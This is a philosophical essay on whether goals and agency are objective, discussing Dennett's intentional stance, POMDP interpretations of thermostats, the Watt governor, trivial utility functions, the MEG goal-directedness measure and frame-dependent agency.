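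Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Daniel Dennett's thought experiment about Martians who watch a stock exchange and see only vast swarms of particles. They are such good physicists that they can predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will give the closing value of the Dow Jones index. They never need to treat anyone as having beliefs or desires, so from their point of view we seem to have none.

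Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something objective. When a broker orders shares by telephone, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the broker could have used other fingers or other words, and the market would have responded in the same way. These alternatives are all orders for the same shares, and a Martian who never groups them together misses this, however well it predicts each one.

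The thermostat is a simpler case. A Martian could calculate the path of every particle in the model room for a thousand different starting temperatures and never notice that the room always ended up between 19 and 21 °C.

The argument shows that a pattern need not depend on anyone's ignorance. The Martians already have all the information they need, and they could find the pattern by looking for shorter descriptions. But they may not have to describe it in terms of goals and beliefs. They could follow Nagel's account and say that the room enters a certain set of states and returns to them after a disturbance, without treating anything as an agent.

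### Whether a useful description can explain anything

In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that usefulness cannot make a belief or desire real. They take Dennett to hold that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, only a way of talking that we cannot do without in practice. But Dennett also argues from evolution that creatures mostly believe truths, because false beliefs would not help them survive. Fodor and Lepore reply that creatures can hardly benefit from beliefs they do not really have.

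They illustrate the wider point with a forest that protects the soil beneath it. We could tell children that Father Erosion wants to wash the soil away and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him. The story may help them remember the facts, but telling it makes no difference to whether protecting the soil is a function of the trees.

Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, says that this objection forces a false choice between beliefs as things in the head and no beliefs at all. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points and not parts of an object. Sailors know that a low centre of gravity helps a boat to stay upright, but by Fodor and Lepore's reasoning it cannot help, because the boat does not really have one.

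*Real Patterns* adds that we can test such explanations by experiment. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. Dennett concludes that the right way to explain the crowd is at the level of people's beliefs.

This is a good answer to the idea that only concrete parts can explain anything. But beliefs differ from centres of gravity in an important way, because two equally successful interpreters may ascribe different beliefs to Ella, while everyone who knows how a boat's mass is distributed will calculate the same centre of gravity. Dennett rejects the philosopher Donald Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions, and the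 same objection applies to his own comparison with centres of gravity.

### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Dennett does not say exactly how well the intentional stance has to work. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a yes-or-no test for machines whose inner workings we already know. The test is whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs.

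Their machine has a set of internal states. At each step it gives an output, which depends only on its present state, and receives an input. It then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness.

The interpretation treats the machine as if it faced a decision problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The world is always in one of several hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine a reward, as well as the probabilities of the next state and of the signal the agent receives. Solving the problem means choosing actions that maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

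An interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state of the machine, in the form of a probability for each hidden state. It must meet two conditions:

- *Consistent beliefs*: when an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives for the old belief, the machine's action and the input.
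- *Optimal actions*: the output in each state must be the best action for an agent with the belief assigned to that state.

If the old belief is *b*, the action is *a* and the input is *i*, then the new belief *b*′ must give each hidden state *h*′ the probability

*b*′(*h*′) = Σ P(*h*′, *i* | *h*, *a*) *b*(*h*) / P(*i*).

The sum is over the possible old hidden states *h*, and P(*i*) is the probability of the input *i* given the old belief and the action. If P(*i*) is zero, the condition imposes no constraint.

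A simple thermostat with two internal states shows how this works. A "cold" reading puts it in state C, which turns the heater on, and a "warm" reading puts it in state W, which turns the heater off. Suppose we say that the room is equally likely to be cold or warm at each step, whatever happened before, and that readings are right 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for heating a cold room or not heating a warm one, and 0 otherwise.

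After a "cold" reading, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 that the room is cold. State C must therefore stand for a 90% belief that the room is cold and, by the same reasoning, W for a 10% belief. Assigning a 30% belief to W would make the interpretation inconsistent. The best action is to heat in C and not in W, so the thermostat meets both conditions.

This interpretation is wrong about real rooms, because it implies that the heater never warms anything. Biehl and Virgo allow this, since they require an agent's beliefs to be consistent with one another and with its inputs, but not to be correct. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

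The thermostat also passes under a very different interpretation. Suppose its readings are *wrong* 90% of the time, and it is rewarded for heating warm rooms and leaving cold ones unheated. State C now means a 90% belief that the room is warm, and turning the heater on is again the best action. So we can read the same device either as trying to warm cold rooms with a good sensor or as trying to overheat warm ones with a bad sensor.

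Biehl and Virgo propose using the word "agent" for the machine together with the decision problem. This fits the fourth view closely, since the machine alone is not an agent by their definition. They say theirs is only one possible definition. It requires exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes anything that only approximates Bayes' rule.

### Attributing goals from behaviour alone

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system by how it would behave, without referring to its internal states. Their description, which they call a transducer, gives the probability of each possible output after any sequence of inputs and outputs.

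The observer attributes to the system an imagined environment with a success signal. The environment represents what the system believes about its surroundings, and the signal represents its goal. The signal may occur at any step, and the system may be unable to detect it. An attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour is optimal for the imagined environment, meaning that no other behaviour would give a higher probability of at least one success there. The definition does not refer to the real environment.

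An observer can generally make many attributions to the same system, and these may be very different. McGregor and colleagues see this as a strength. They think an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it.

They also prove that any behaviour involving no chance is the only optimal behaviour in some imagined environment. For instance, the system might believe that any departure from what it actually does would rule out success for ever. Every system, random or not, has at least a trivial attribution, which supports the charge that people can ascribe goals to anything. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems even in principle.

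The permissible beliefs can also change in a surprising way. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X; otherwise, it enters Y. It cannot detect which environment it is in. At the second step, action A succeeds only in X, and action B only in Y. Choosing A leaves the chance of at least one success at 90%, because A helps only if the system has already succeeded. Choosing B raises the chance to 100%.

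An optimal system therefore chooses B, although it is probably in X. This choice makes sense if we treat the system as certain that it has not yet succeeded. It would look like a mistake if we instead ascribed a 90% belief in X to the system and assumed that it was trying to succeed from then on. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always update an optimal system's beliefs by Bayes' rule plus the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. This does not hold for every system with limited memory.

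McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not determine which attributions are better or more natural, so it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some things than for others. The emphasis on short descriptions in *Real Patterns* could fill part of this gap. "It must do exactly what it does or fail" compresses nothing, because it has to include a full account of the behaviour, whereas "It keeps the room between 19 and 21 °C" is much shorter than such an account.

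### The Watt governor as coupled dynamics

In the Watt governor, which Nagel used as an example, the weighted arms rise as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made this device a standard example of control without representation. A computer doing the same job would measure the flywheel's speed and work out how to adjust the valve, whereas the governor's parts just push and pull on one another. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that this is the main reason people are reluctant to say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed.

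Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, describe the governor twice, beginning with mechanics. If *θ* is the angle of the arms from the vertical and *ω* is the speed of the flywheel, the equations are

*θ*″ = *n*²*ω*² sin *θ* cos *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − (*b*/*m*)*θ*′

*Iω*′ = *k* cos *θ* − *G*.

One dash means a rate of change, and two mean the rate at which that rate changes. In the first equation, spinning lifts the arms, gravity pulls them down and friction slows their movement. Here *n* is the gear ratio, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arms, *m* the mass of the weights and *b* the friction. In the second equation, the steam drives the flywheel with torque *k* cos *θ*, which falls as the arms rise, and the load resists with torque *G*. *I* measures how hard it is to change the flywheel's speed.

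The engine runs steadily when cos *θ* = *G*/*k* and *n*²*ω*² = *g*/(*l* cos *θ*). Suppose the arms are 25 cm long and spin at the same speed as the flywheel. If the load is 80% of the largest torque the steam can supply, the arms settle at 37° and the engine at 67 revolutions per minute. If the load falls to 70%, the arms rise to 46° and the engine settles at about 71. If the valve stayed in its old position, the engine would keep accelerating.

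The equations also show that the engine settles after a small disturbance only if *b*/*m* is greater than 2*G*/(*Iω*). With less friction, the arms and the engine's speed swing more and more widely, like the torpedo whose steering was too strong.

### The same governor as a predictor

The second description uses *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the difference between what an agent predicts and what it senses. Baltieri and colleagues imagine an agent that senses only the angle of the arms and has this model of where the angle comes from:

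*θ* = *x* + *z*

*x*′ = −*α*(*x* − *θ*₀) + *w*.

Here *x* is a hidden state of the engine, and *θ*₀ is the angle at which the arms would settle under the present load. The agent assumes that *x* returns to *θ*₀ at a rate set by *α*, while *z* and *w* stand for its uncertainty. It keeps an estimate of *x* and tries to minimise a weighted sum of two squared errors. One is the gap between the angle it senses and its estimate. The other is the gap between how the estimate is changing and how *x* should change under the model. The agent can reduce these errors by revising the estimate, which counts as perception, or by changing the angle, which counts as action.

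Two assumptions turn this into the equation for the engine. The first is that *α* is very large, so the estimate goes to *θ*₀ almost at once and only action is left to reduce the error. The second sets the strength of the agent's response to match the engine. The agent's action then changes at the rate

−(*k*/*I*) sin *θ*₀ (*θ* − *θ*₀),

which is also how fast the engine's speed changes, according to the mechanical equations, when the arms are slightly away from *θ*₀.

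Suppose *k*/*I* is 2.5 per second squared and the arms are at 42° instead of 37°. This formula gives a slowdown of 1.25 revolutions per minute every second, and the full mechanical equation gives 1.32. We can say that the valve has closed a little, so the steam pushes less hard than the load. We can also say that the agent expected 37°, sensed 42° and acted to correct the error.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that it would be a category mistake to look for the agent's model inside the governor. The uncertainties *z* and *w* and the large value of *α* come from the scientist describing the governor. They compare the governor with electrons, which repel one another according to their distance, though it would be odd to say that an electron calculates the distance first. They also point out that we could instead treat the engine as an agent that controls what it observes of the governor.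 They still regard active inference as a useful mathematical language for connecting ideas from different sciences.

The two descriptions match only in part, because the derivation recovers the equation for the engine but not the one for the arms. The derivation assumes that the agent's actions change the angle in a fixed proportion, and under that assumption the error always shrinks. The mechanical equations show that the error can grow if there is too little friction, so an engineer needs them to determine whether a governor will be stable.

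The predictive description also does poorly by the standard of *Real Patterns*, because it adds an estimate and two kinds of uncertainty to reach a result that takes one line of mechanics. "It keeps the engine at around 70 revolutions per minute" describes the pattern far more compactly, without mentioning predictions.

None of this shows that brains lack internal models. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts that the governor is better described as *being* a model of its environment, from an observer's perspective, than as *having* one. But it holds that brains that predict their sensory input are better described as having models. Its test is whether the hypothesis that a system has a model leads to new predictions we can check.

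Suppose the load on an engine drops at noon every day. A controller that had learned this might begin to close the valve just before noon, even on a day when the load stayed the same. Watt's governor would do nothing until the engine's speed changed.

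## Whether everything can be described as pursuing a goal

If a goal is whatever helps an observer predict behaviour, a critic can ask whether anything lacks a goal, because for any behaviour one can write down a goal that it achieves perfectly.

### Two ways to fit a goal to anything

Suppose a system produces one output at each step. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next output. Now define a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are:

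*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would produce *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Over 100 steps, the highest possible total is 100. The system scores 100, and anything that behaves differently even once scores less. So the system maximises *U*, whatever the system is. If its outputs are partly random, *U* can give 1 to every output that has some chance of occurring. The system still scores 100, but so does any other system that produces only those outputs.

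An even simpler case comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the rewards a system is pursuing from its behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good, so every system does as well as it could. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell discussed the wider problem that a large set of reward functions fits any one behaviour. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward but does not by itself exclude *U*.

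In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use a thermostat and a rock as examples of things that can be described as having goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can count as having that as its goal. A rock can have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. These examples are one step in a longer argument that agency depends on prior choices.

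### What the argument threatens

The argument is a problem for any view that identifies goals by behaviour alone. The problem is most serious for the view that goals are an observer's way of predicting a system's behaviour, because *U* fits everything the system does.

On Nagel's stricter account, a system has to reach its goal state from many starting points and after disturbances. But a system can often meet that requirement if we are free to choose any variable to describe it. For example, if people kick a stone around a field, its distance from the place where the latest kick will leave it returns to zero after every kick, wherever it starts. The entropy of this distance also falls, which Samengo takes to be enough for someone to ascribe a goal. We could exclude the stone by requiring a separate part that compensates for disturbances, but then we would no longer be relying on behaviour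 alone.

The machinery view is less likely to count everything as goal-directed, because a stone, for example, has no part that senses anything. But someone who finds a sensor and a switch in a system must still identify the goal these parts serve. If they infer that goal from the system's behaviour, *U* is again a candidate.

Some goal ascriptions are still better than others. A sufficiently complicated curve can pass through any ten points on a graph, but not all curves that do so are equally good guides to the eleventh. We can write out *U* for a thermostat only if we already know what the thermostat does in every situation. Someone who has watched it only in October therefore can't use *U* to predict what it will do in January, but can use "it keeps the room between 19 and 21 °C". The zero reward can't be used to predict its behaviour in either month. Even McGregor and colleagues, who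 proved that a trivial goal is always available, suspect that explaining a real agent by a goal of doing exactly what it does is rarely, if ever, fruitful.

So it is easier to find a goal that fits a system's behaviour than to explain why one goal fits better than another. Researchers have appealed to how simple the goal is, whether it still predicts behaviour in new circumstances, and how much more accurate its predictions are than guesses.

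### Simplicity

Simplicity counts against *U* if *U* is a list. Suppose an engineer tests the thermostat at every whole temperature from 0 to 40 °C, once with the heater already on and once with it off. A list of what the heater does next in each of these 82 cases takes 82 bits. Specifying two thresholds from the 41 temperatures takes about 11 bits, plus a short rule for using them.

But *U* can reward following a rule, so it need not be a list. The rule "switch on at 19 °C, switch off at 21 °C and otherwise change nothing" also needs only two thresholds.

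Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general result. They explain behaviour by a pair: a reward function, and a *planner* that turns a reward function into behaviour. Neither predicts anything without the other. These three trivial pairs fit any behaviour without randomness:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward
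- a reward of 1 for the action the system takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for the action the system takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the behaviour's shortest description. The trivial pairs add only a few instructions to that description, so they are always among the simplest pairs that fit, as long as the programming language used to measure simplicity can express a few basic operations briefly.

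Every description that pairs a goal with a way of choosing actions has an opposite that is about equally simple. If we can say that a thermostat is competently trying to keep a room comfortable, we can also say that it is trying to make the room uncomfortable and always picks the worst action for that purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with people, whose mistakes are systematic. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of what people want has to describe many such biases. They conjecture that it is therefore probably longer than the trivial accounts, so simplicity would favour the wrong one. A thermostat is so regular that the sensible account of it is about as short as the trivial ones, so simplicity doesn't favour any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude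 that observers need assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply.

### New circumstances

A goal ascribed from one set of observations may not fit the next. When it is −4 °C outside, a heater that has jammed on keeps the model room between 19 and 21 °C, just as a working thermostat does, so the same goal can be ascribed to both. If the weather warms to 5 °C, the room with the jammed heater rises to 29 °C, while the room with the thermostat stays between 19 and 21 °C.

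Cao, Cohen and Szpruch made a similar point mathematically in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Watching an agent in one environment isn't enough to identify its reward function, but watching it in sufficiently different environments can identify the function except for an added constant. Their result applies to agents that choose well but with a certain kind of randomness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists other strong assumptions under which experiments could in principle identify a goal. The observer must see everything and be able to design the environments, and the agent must maximise its utility perfectly, even in environments that are new to it.

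Without some assumption of competence, no number of new environments would be enough to identify the thermostat's goal, because the thermostat that is incompetently trying to make rooms uncomfortable does the same thing as the sensible one in every environment. No test can rule out *U* either, because someone can extend it to fit each new result. But they can do this only after seeing the result, whereas the 19–21 °C goal predicts it.

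### Predictive gain over guessing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built a measure on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals when they help us to predict. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does:

MEG_U(*π*) = max E_π[ Σ ( log *π*′(*D* | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(*D*)|) ) ].

Here *π* is the system's *policy*, the probability of each choice in each situation. The sum is over its decisions. For each decision *D*, Pa_D is what the system can respond to and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options, so the second logarithm is the score for guessing at random. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

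The policy *π*′ is a model of something that pursues the utility function *U*, which can now be any utility function. MacDermott and colleagues didn't want to assume that only perfect agents have goals, so they use one model for each possible average utility. Each model reaches its average and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula takes the maximum over these models, which means it uses the one that predicts the system best.

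In their example, a mouse starts between two squares, sees cheese on one of them, and moves left or right. For a single choice like this, a model gives each option a probability proportional to e^(*βu*), where *u* is the option's expected utility. If *β* is zero, both options are equally likely. If *β* is large and positive, the better option is almost certain, and if *β* is negative, the worse one is more likely.

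Suppose cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best model has *β* = ln 3, or about 1.1, and assigns that choice a probability of 90%. It scores 0.85 bits higher than a coin flip when the mouse goes towards the cheese and 2.32 bits lower when it doesn't. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits per choice.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Gain over a coin flip, in bits per choice |
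|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

A mouse that avoids cheese scores as highly as one that seeks it just as reliably. MacDermott and colleagues say one could make the avoiding mouse's score negative, but they leave it positive for simplicity. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score either.

The measure correctly gives a gain of zero when the reward is always zero, because every policy then earns the same and the only model is a random choice. It doesn't by itself rule out the trivial utility function that rewards a system for doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score if its own actions can be the goal. They avoid this by scoring only outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

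Even then, a broken thermostat can score highly. Suppose a room is equally likely to start out cold or comfortable. Heating makes a cold room comfortable and a comfortable room hot, and without heating the room stays as it is. If the goal is a comfortable room, a working thermostat scores 1 bit per choice, and one that has jammed on scores nothing because it is right only half the time. If the goal is for the room to be as hot as possible, the jammed thermostat scores 1 bit and the working one scores nothing. So MEG can't rule out that the jammed thermostat is trying to make the room hot. To tell the jam from a preference for heat, an experimenter would have to change what the switch does.

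### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this definition gives odd results in simple cases. In a grid without cheese, every route is an equally good way to get cheese. They say wandering at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that anything would count as goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence.

But MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero if nothing it does can affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score anything can get in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but it only means the grid provides no evidence about which systems are pursuing the cheese.

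If anything, this case suggests the measure is too strict. A hungry mouse might search the empty grid for an hour and still score zero for cheese. An experimenter can get some evidence by adding trials with cheese. If half the trials have cheese and the mouse heads for it 90% of the time in those, its score averages 0.27 bits per choice across all trials.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the mouse with a stone. It can't move, so its random behaviour is the same as its best behaviour. They concede that the proof may already cover this case. It does, because a stone has only one option, so guessing always predicts what it does and attributing a goal to it can't improve the prediction.

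They are less sure about a case where a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say the answer depends on how we formalise the case and what counts as affecting the utility. The mouse's choice affects its position, which could affect whether it is swallowed, so a causal diagram might not meet the theorem's formal condition. However, the proof requires only that every policy gives the same average utility, which is true here, so the score is again zero. The score could be higher if the modeller chose a different outcome, such as which side the mouse was on when the black hole swallowed it.

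These three objections to the measure mostly fail, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that researchers could easily address such problems. Their stronger objection is a practical one, based on adding a second mouse and letting each mouse's choice depend on the other's. The causal diagrams behind MEG can't contain loops, and the methods they discuss for handling such cases quickly require too much computation. This limits where researchers can use MEG, but a measure can be objective even if it is hard to calculate.

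### Telling a goal from a finer one

Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection concerns *granularity*, the difficulty of distinguishing a goal from a more specific one. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal may be that piece, any cheese, one of the cheese's ingredients or an end to its hunger. We can add another condition to the description of any goal, and the same behaviour may fit both versions.

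Experiments can separate particular pairs of goals. If all the cheese is cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" each gain 0.53 bits per choice for the mouse that goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. If half the trials use brie instead and the mouse approaches it just as often, "cheese" still gains 0.53 bits but "cheddar" gains only 0.27, because it gives no prediction for the brie trials.

No series of trials could exclude every finer goal, such as "cheese until the end of next year". But every hypothesis about unobserved cases has this problem, including hypotheses about gravity, so this is no special reason to think goals are subjective.

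MEG tends to give narrow goals higher scores, though. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a simulated grid, where an agent tries to reach a goal region while the wind blows it towards a cliff. When they lengthened the region from one square to four, the score for the agent's actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. (They use natural logarithms, so these aren't in bits.) More policies now did well, so doing well was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the region. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, and the scores found this way stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real one. Yet the other squares carried the same reward, and the agent would presumably have gone to them if something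 had blocked the nearest ones.

Means and ends are hard to separate for a similar reason. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through some earlier step, the system scores at least as high for the earlier step as for the outcome. If the mouse can eat only by being where the cheese is, it can't score higher for eating than for being there.

Granularity is therefore mainly a problem of choosing how to describe the goal. A researcher using MEG chooses which goals to compare and which outcomes to record. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score will be misleadingly low if the researcher doesn't measure the variable the system is pursuing, and that it may change if the researcher records an outcome in finer detail.

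### Replies and newer measures

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, responds to the worry that goals are mere interpretation. It argues that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because using it requires specifying which candidate goals are being compared. The paper adds that a high score shows only that the behaviour comes close to maximising *some* utility function, which need not be the agent's own.

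Another grid experiment supports this caution. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for a known reward, then made the agent move at random 10% of the time. The known reward scored 2.4, but the neural network found a utility function that scored 26.1. That function therefore predicted the agent's behaviour better than the reward used to calculate its policy.

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that such measures are objective, though they accept their use if researchers state the assumptions behind them and those assumptions are suitable. This is reasonable, but it leaves less up to the observer than their title suggests. An observer chooses whether to test for cheese as a goal, but a mouse that goes towards the cheese half the time can't score above zero on that test, whoever runs it.

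MEG also does not separate having a goal from being good at reaching it. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might find the cheese 70% of the time at best. If it does so, its MEG score is only 0.12 bits per choice, although it is using all the ability it has. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate goal-directedness from ability. It tests a system's abilities, works out the best the system could achieve with them, and compares this with what it does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that in language models, goal-directedness measured in this way was distinct from performance and carried over between tasks.

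That 2026 paper also proposes judging an agent's behaviour by what the agent believes, as well as by the facts. This would help with cases like the candle beside the thermostat, where the thermostat responds correctly to a wrong reading. However, if an observer is free to ascribe any belief, the triviality argument applies again, because a suitable false belief can make any action look like the best way to reach any goal. The observer therefore needs evidence for the beliefs beyond the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

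## Whether anything in the system picks out the right description

A mouse's score for seeking cheese is a fact, but only once a researcher has chosen to test for cheese. The thermostat's limits of −5 and 21 °C are also a fact, given a chosen list of variables. These choices would matter less if something about the system made one of them better than the others. One candidate is the way the system's states lead to one another. Another is that some systems keep themselves in existence, though this applies mainly to living things.

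### The choices behind calling something an agent

Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that measuring a system's agency requires four choices that nothing in the system determines. They take their definition of an agent largely from the cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent, on this definition, has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adjusts its actions in light of those goals. Each condition requires one of the four choices, which they together call a *reference frame*.

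The boundary between a system and its surroundings is the easiest to see. Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, suppose a computer program uses a random number generator to decide whether to go left or right. If we draw the boundary around both, the system acts at random. If we leave the generator outside and treat its numbers as input, the program follows a fixed rule, such as "left on even numbers, right on odd ones". Abel and colleagues cite work by the computer scientist Nan Jiang showing that even an agent's best policy can depend on where we draw the boundary.

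A system can move without being the source of its own action. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. Abel and colleagues, following Kenton and others, hold that whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causal variables we use. They say we also need a standard for which goals are meaningful, since a reward of zero fits any behaviour.

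The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat that turns the heater on when the room cools is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if its rule has to change, because it always switches on at 19 °C. A thermostat that learned when the householder was out and lowered its threshold for those times would be adaptive by both standards.

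Abel and colleagues say that they give neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Their supporting claims are also weaker than their conclusion, which is about *any* measurement of agency. They claim only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables lead to opposite verdicts about the source of an action, and their claim about adaptation covers only "many" systems. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out that a stone fails to be an agent in every plausible frame.

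The choices also differ in kind, and some concern only what a word means. When astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excluded Pluto, Pluto's size and orbit stayed the same. Similarly, the two verdicts on whether a thermostat adapts answer different questions that use the same word, and each question has a clear answer. Choosing a boundary is different, because people who agree on every definition can still draw it in different places. Abel and colleagues expect agency to remain frame-dependent however the debates about its definition are resolved. They are probably right that every definition will leave some choices open, but a more precise one could leave fewer.

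### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues go further and call the choices arbitrary. That doesn't follow from their being necessary, as the case of velocity makes clear.

A passenger walks at 1 metre per second towards the front of a train travelling at 30 metres per second. Her speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform, and it makes no sense to ask how fast she is really going. But anyone with a tape measure and a watch can check either figure, and adding 30 to the first gives the second. Some facts are the same in all frames of reference. If the carriage door is 5 metres ahead of her, she reaches it in five seconds, whether timed from the train or the platform.

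Even in mechanics, some frames are better than others. To someone on a merry-go-round, a puck sliding across the floor without friction seems to curve, though nothing is pushing it sideways. The rider can predict the puck's path only by adding forces that no object exerts, which an observer on the ground doesn't need.

Nobody has yet supplied a rule for converting between frames for agency, but we can work out part of one for the thermostat. If the boundary contains only the thermostat, its behaviour is opening and closing an electrical contact. If the boundary also contains the heater, the behaviour is giving out heat. If it contains only the air in the room, no part of the system compensates for anything, and heat arrives from outside. The room stays in the band over the same range of weather in all three cases, so the choice of boundary affects only which object we credit with keeping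 it there.

Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a principle for selecting frames. The choice would then no longer be arbitrary, but several frames might still be equally good, and how many would depend on the system.

### What the dynamics rule out

A device with four states is small enough for us to check every possible grouping. Its rule is

1 → 3, 2 → 4, 3 → 4, 4 → 3.

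From any starting state, the device ends up alternating between states 3 and 4 forever. An observer could sort the states into two groups and record only which group the device is in.

| Grouping | Does the present group fix the next? | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | Yes | The device moves to {3, 4} and stays there |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | Yes | The device alternates between the groups for ever |
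| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | No | {1, 3} sometimes leads to itself and sometimes to {2, 4} |

The grouping in the last row fails because 1 leads to 3, in the same group, while 3 leads to 4, in the other.

There are 15 ways to group four states, including keeping them all separate and lumping them all together. Nine of these groupings are closed, or seven if we exclude those two extremes. In four of the seven, the device reaches one group and stays there, and in the other three it alternates between groups forever. The dynamics therefore rule out some descriptions as incomplete, but the remaining ones include some in which the device settles in one group and some in which it doesn't.

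The two closed groupings in the table do not contradict each other. One records whether the device has arrived, and the other its place in the cycle. Together they give the full description, since a device that is in both {3, 4} and {1, 4} must be in state 4. We can describe a thermostat in the same two ways, by noting whether the room is in the band or by tracking the heater's cycle of 27 minutes on and 16 minutes off. This fits Ashby's remark that observers who seem to disagree may be talking about different systems.

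The ungrouped rule already contains the resting place, because states 1 and 2 lead into states 3 and 4, and nothing leads out of that pair. The pair is the smallest set of states that the device enters from every start and never leaves. The observer does have to decide whether being in either state counts as one outcome, since the device keeps moving between them. We make the same kind of decision about the model room, whose temperature also keeps changing, when we count anything from 19 to 21 °C as one outcome.

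A description may also be closed for the states a system normally visits and fail for others, much as Butterfield says of the equations for fluids. The grouping {1, 3} and {2, 4} fails only at the first step. After that the device is always in 3 or 4, and the two groups alternate perfectly. An observer who arrived one step late would not discover the mistake unless something knocked the device back into state 1 or 2.

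Closure is also not quite the right test for goals, because a closed description has to predict every step, and a statement about a goal can be true without doing that. Suppose we check the model room once an hour when it is 5 °C outside, and record only whether its temperature is inside or outside the band. A room that starts at 10 °C and one that starts at 15 °C are both recorded as "outside", but an hour later only the second is inside. "Outside" therefore doesn't determine the next reading, so the description isn't closed. Still, a room outside the band eventually enters it, and one inside it remains there, which is enough to say that the room reaches the band and stays in it.

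Closure also doesn't separate thermostats from stones. If we check once a minute on a stone rolling down a hillside, it goes from "on the slope" to "at the bottom" and stays there. This description is as closed as any description of a heated room. If something distinguishes the systems that have goals of their own, it isn't having a closed coarse description.

### Purpose as part of the description

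Biologists have proposed that living things are special because they make themselves. Maturana and Varela gave this idea its modern form in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), but they denied that living things have purposes.

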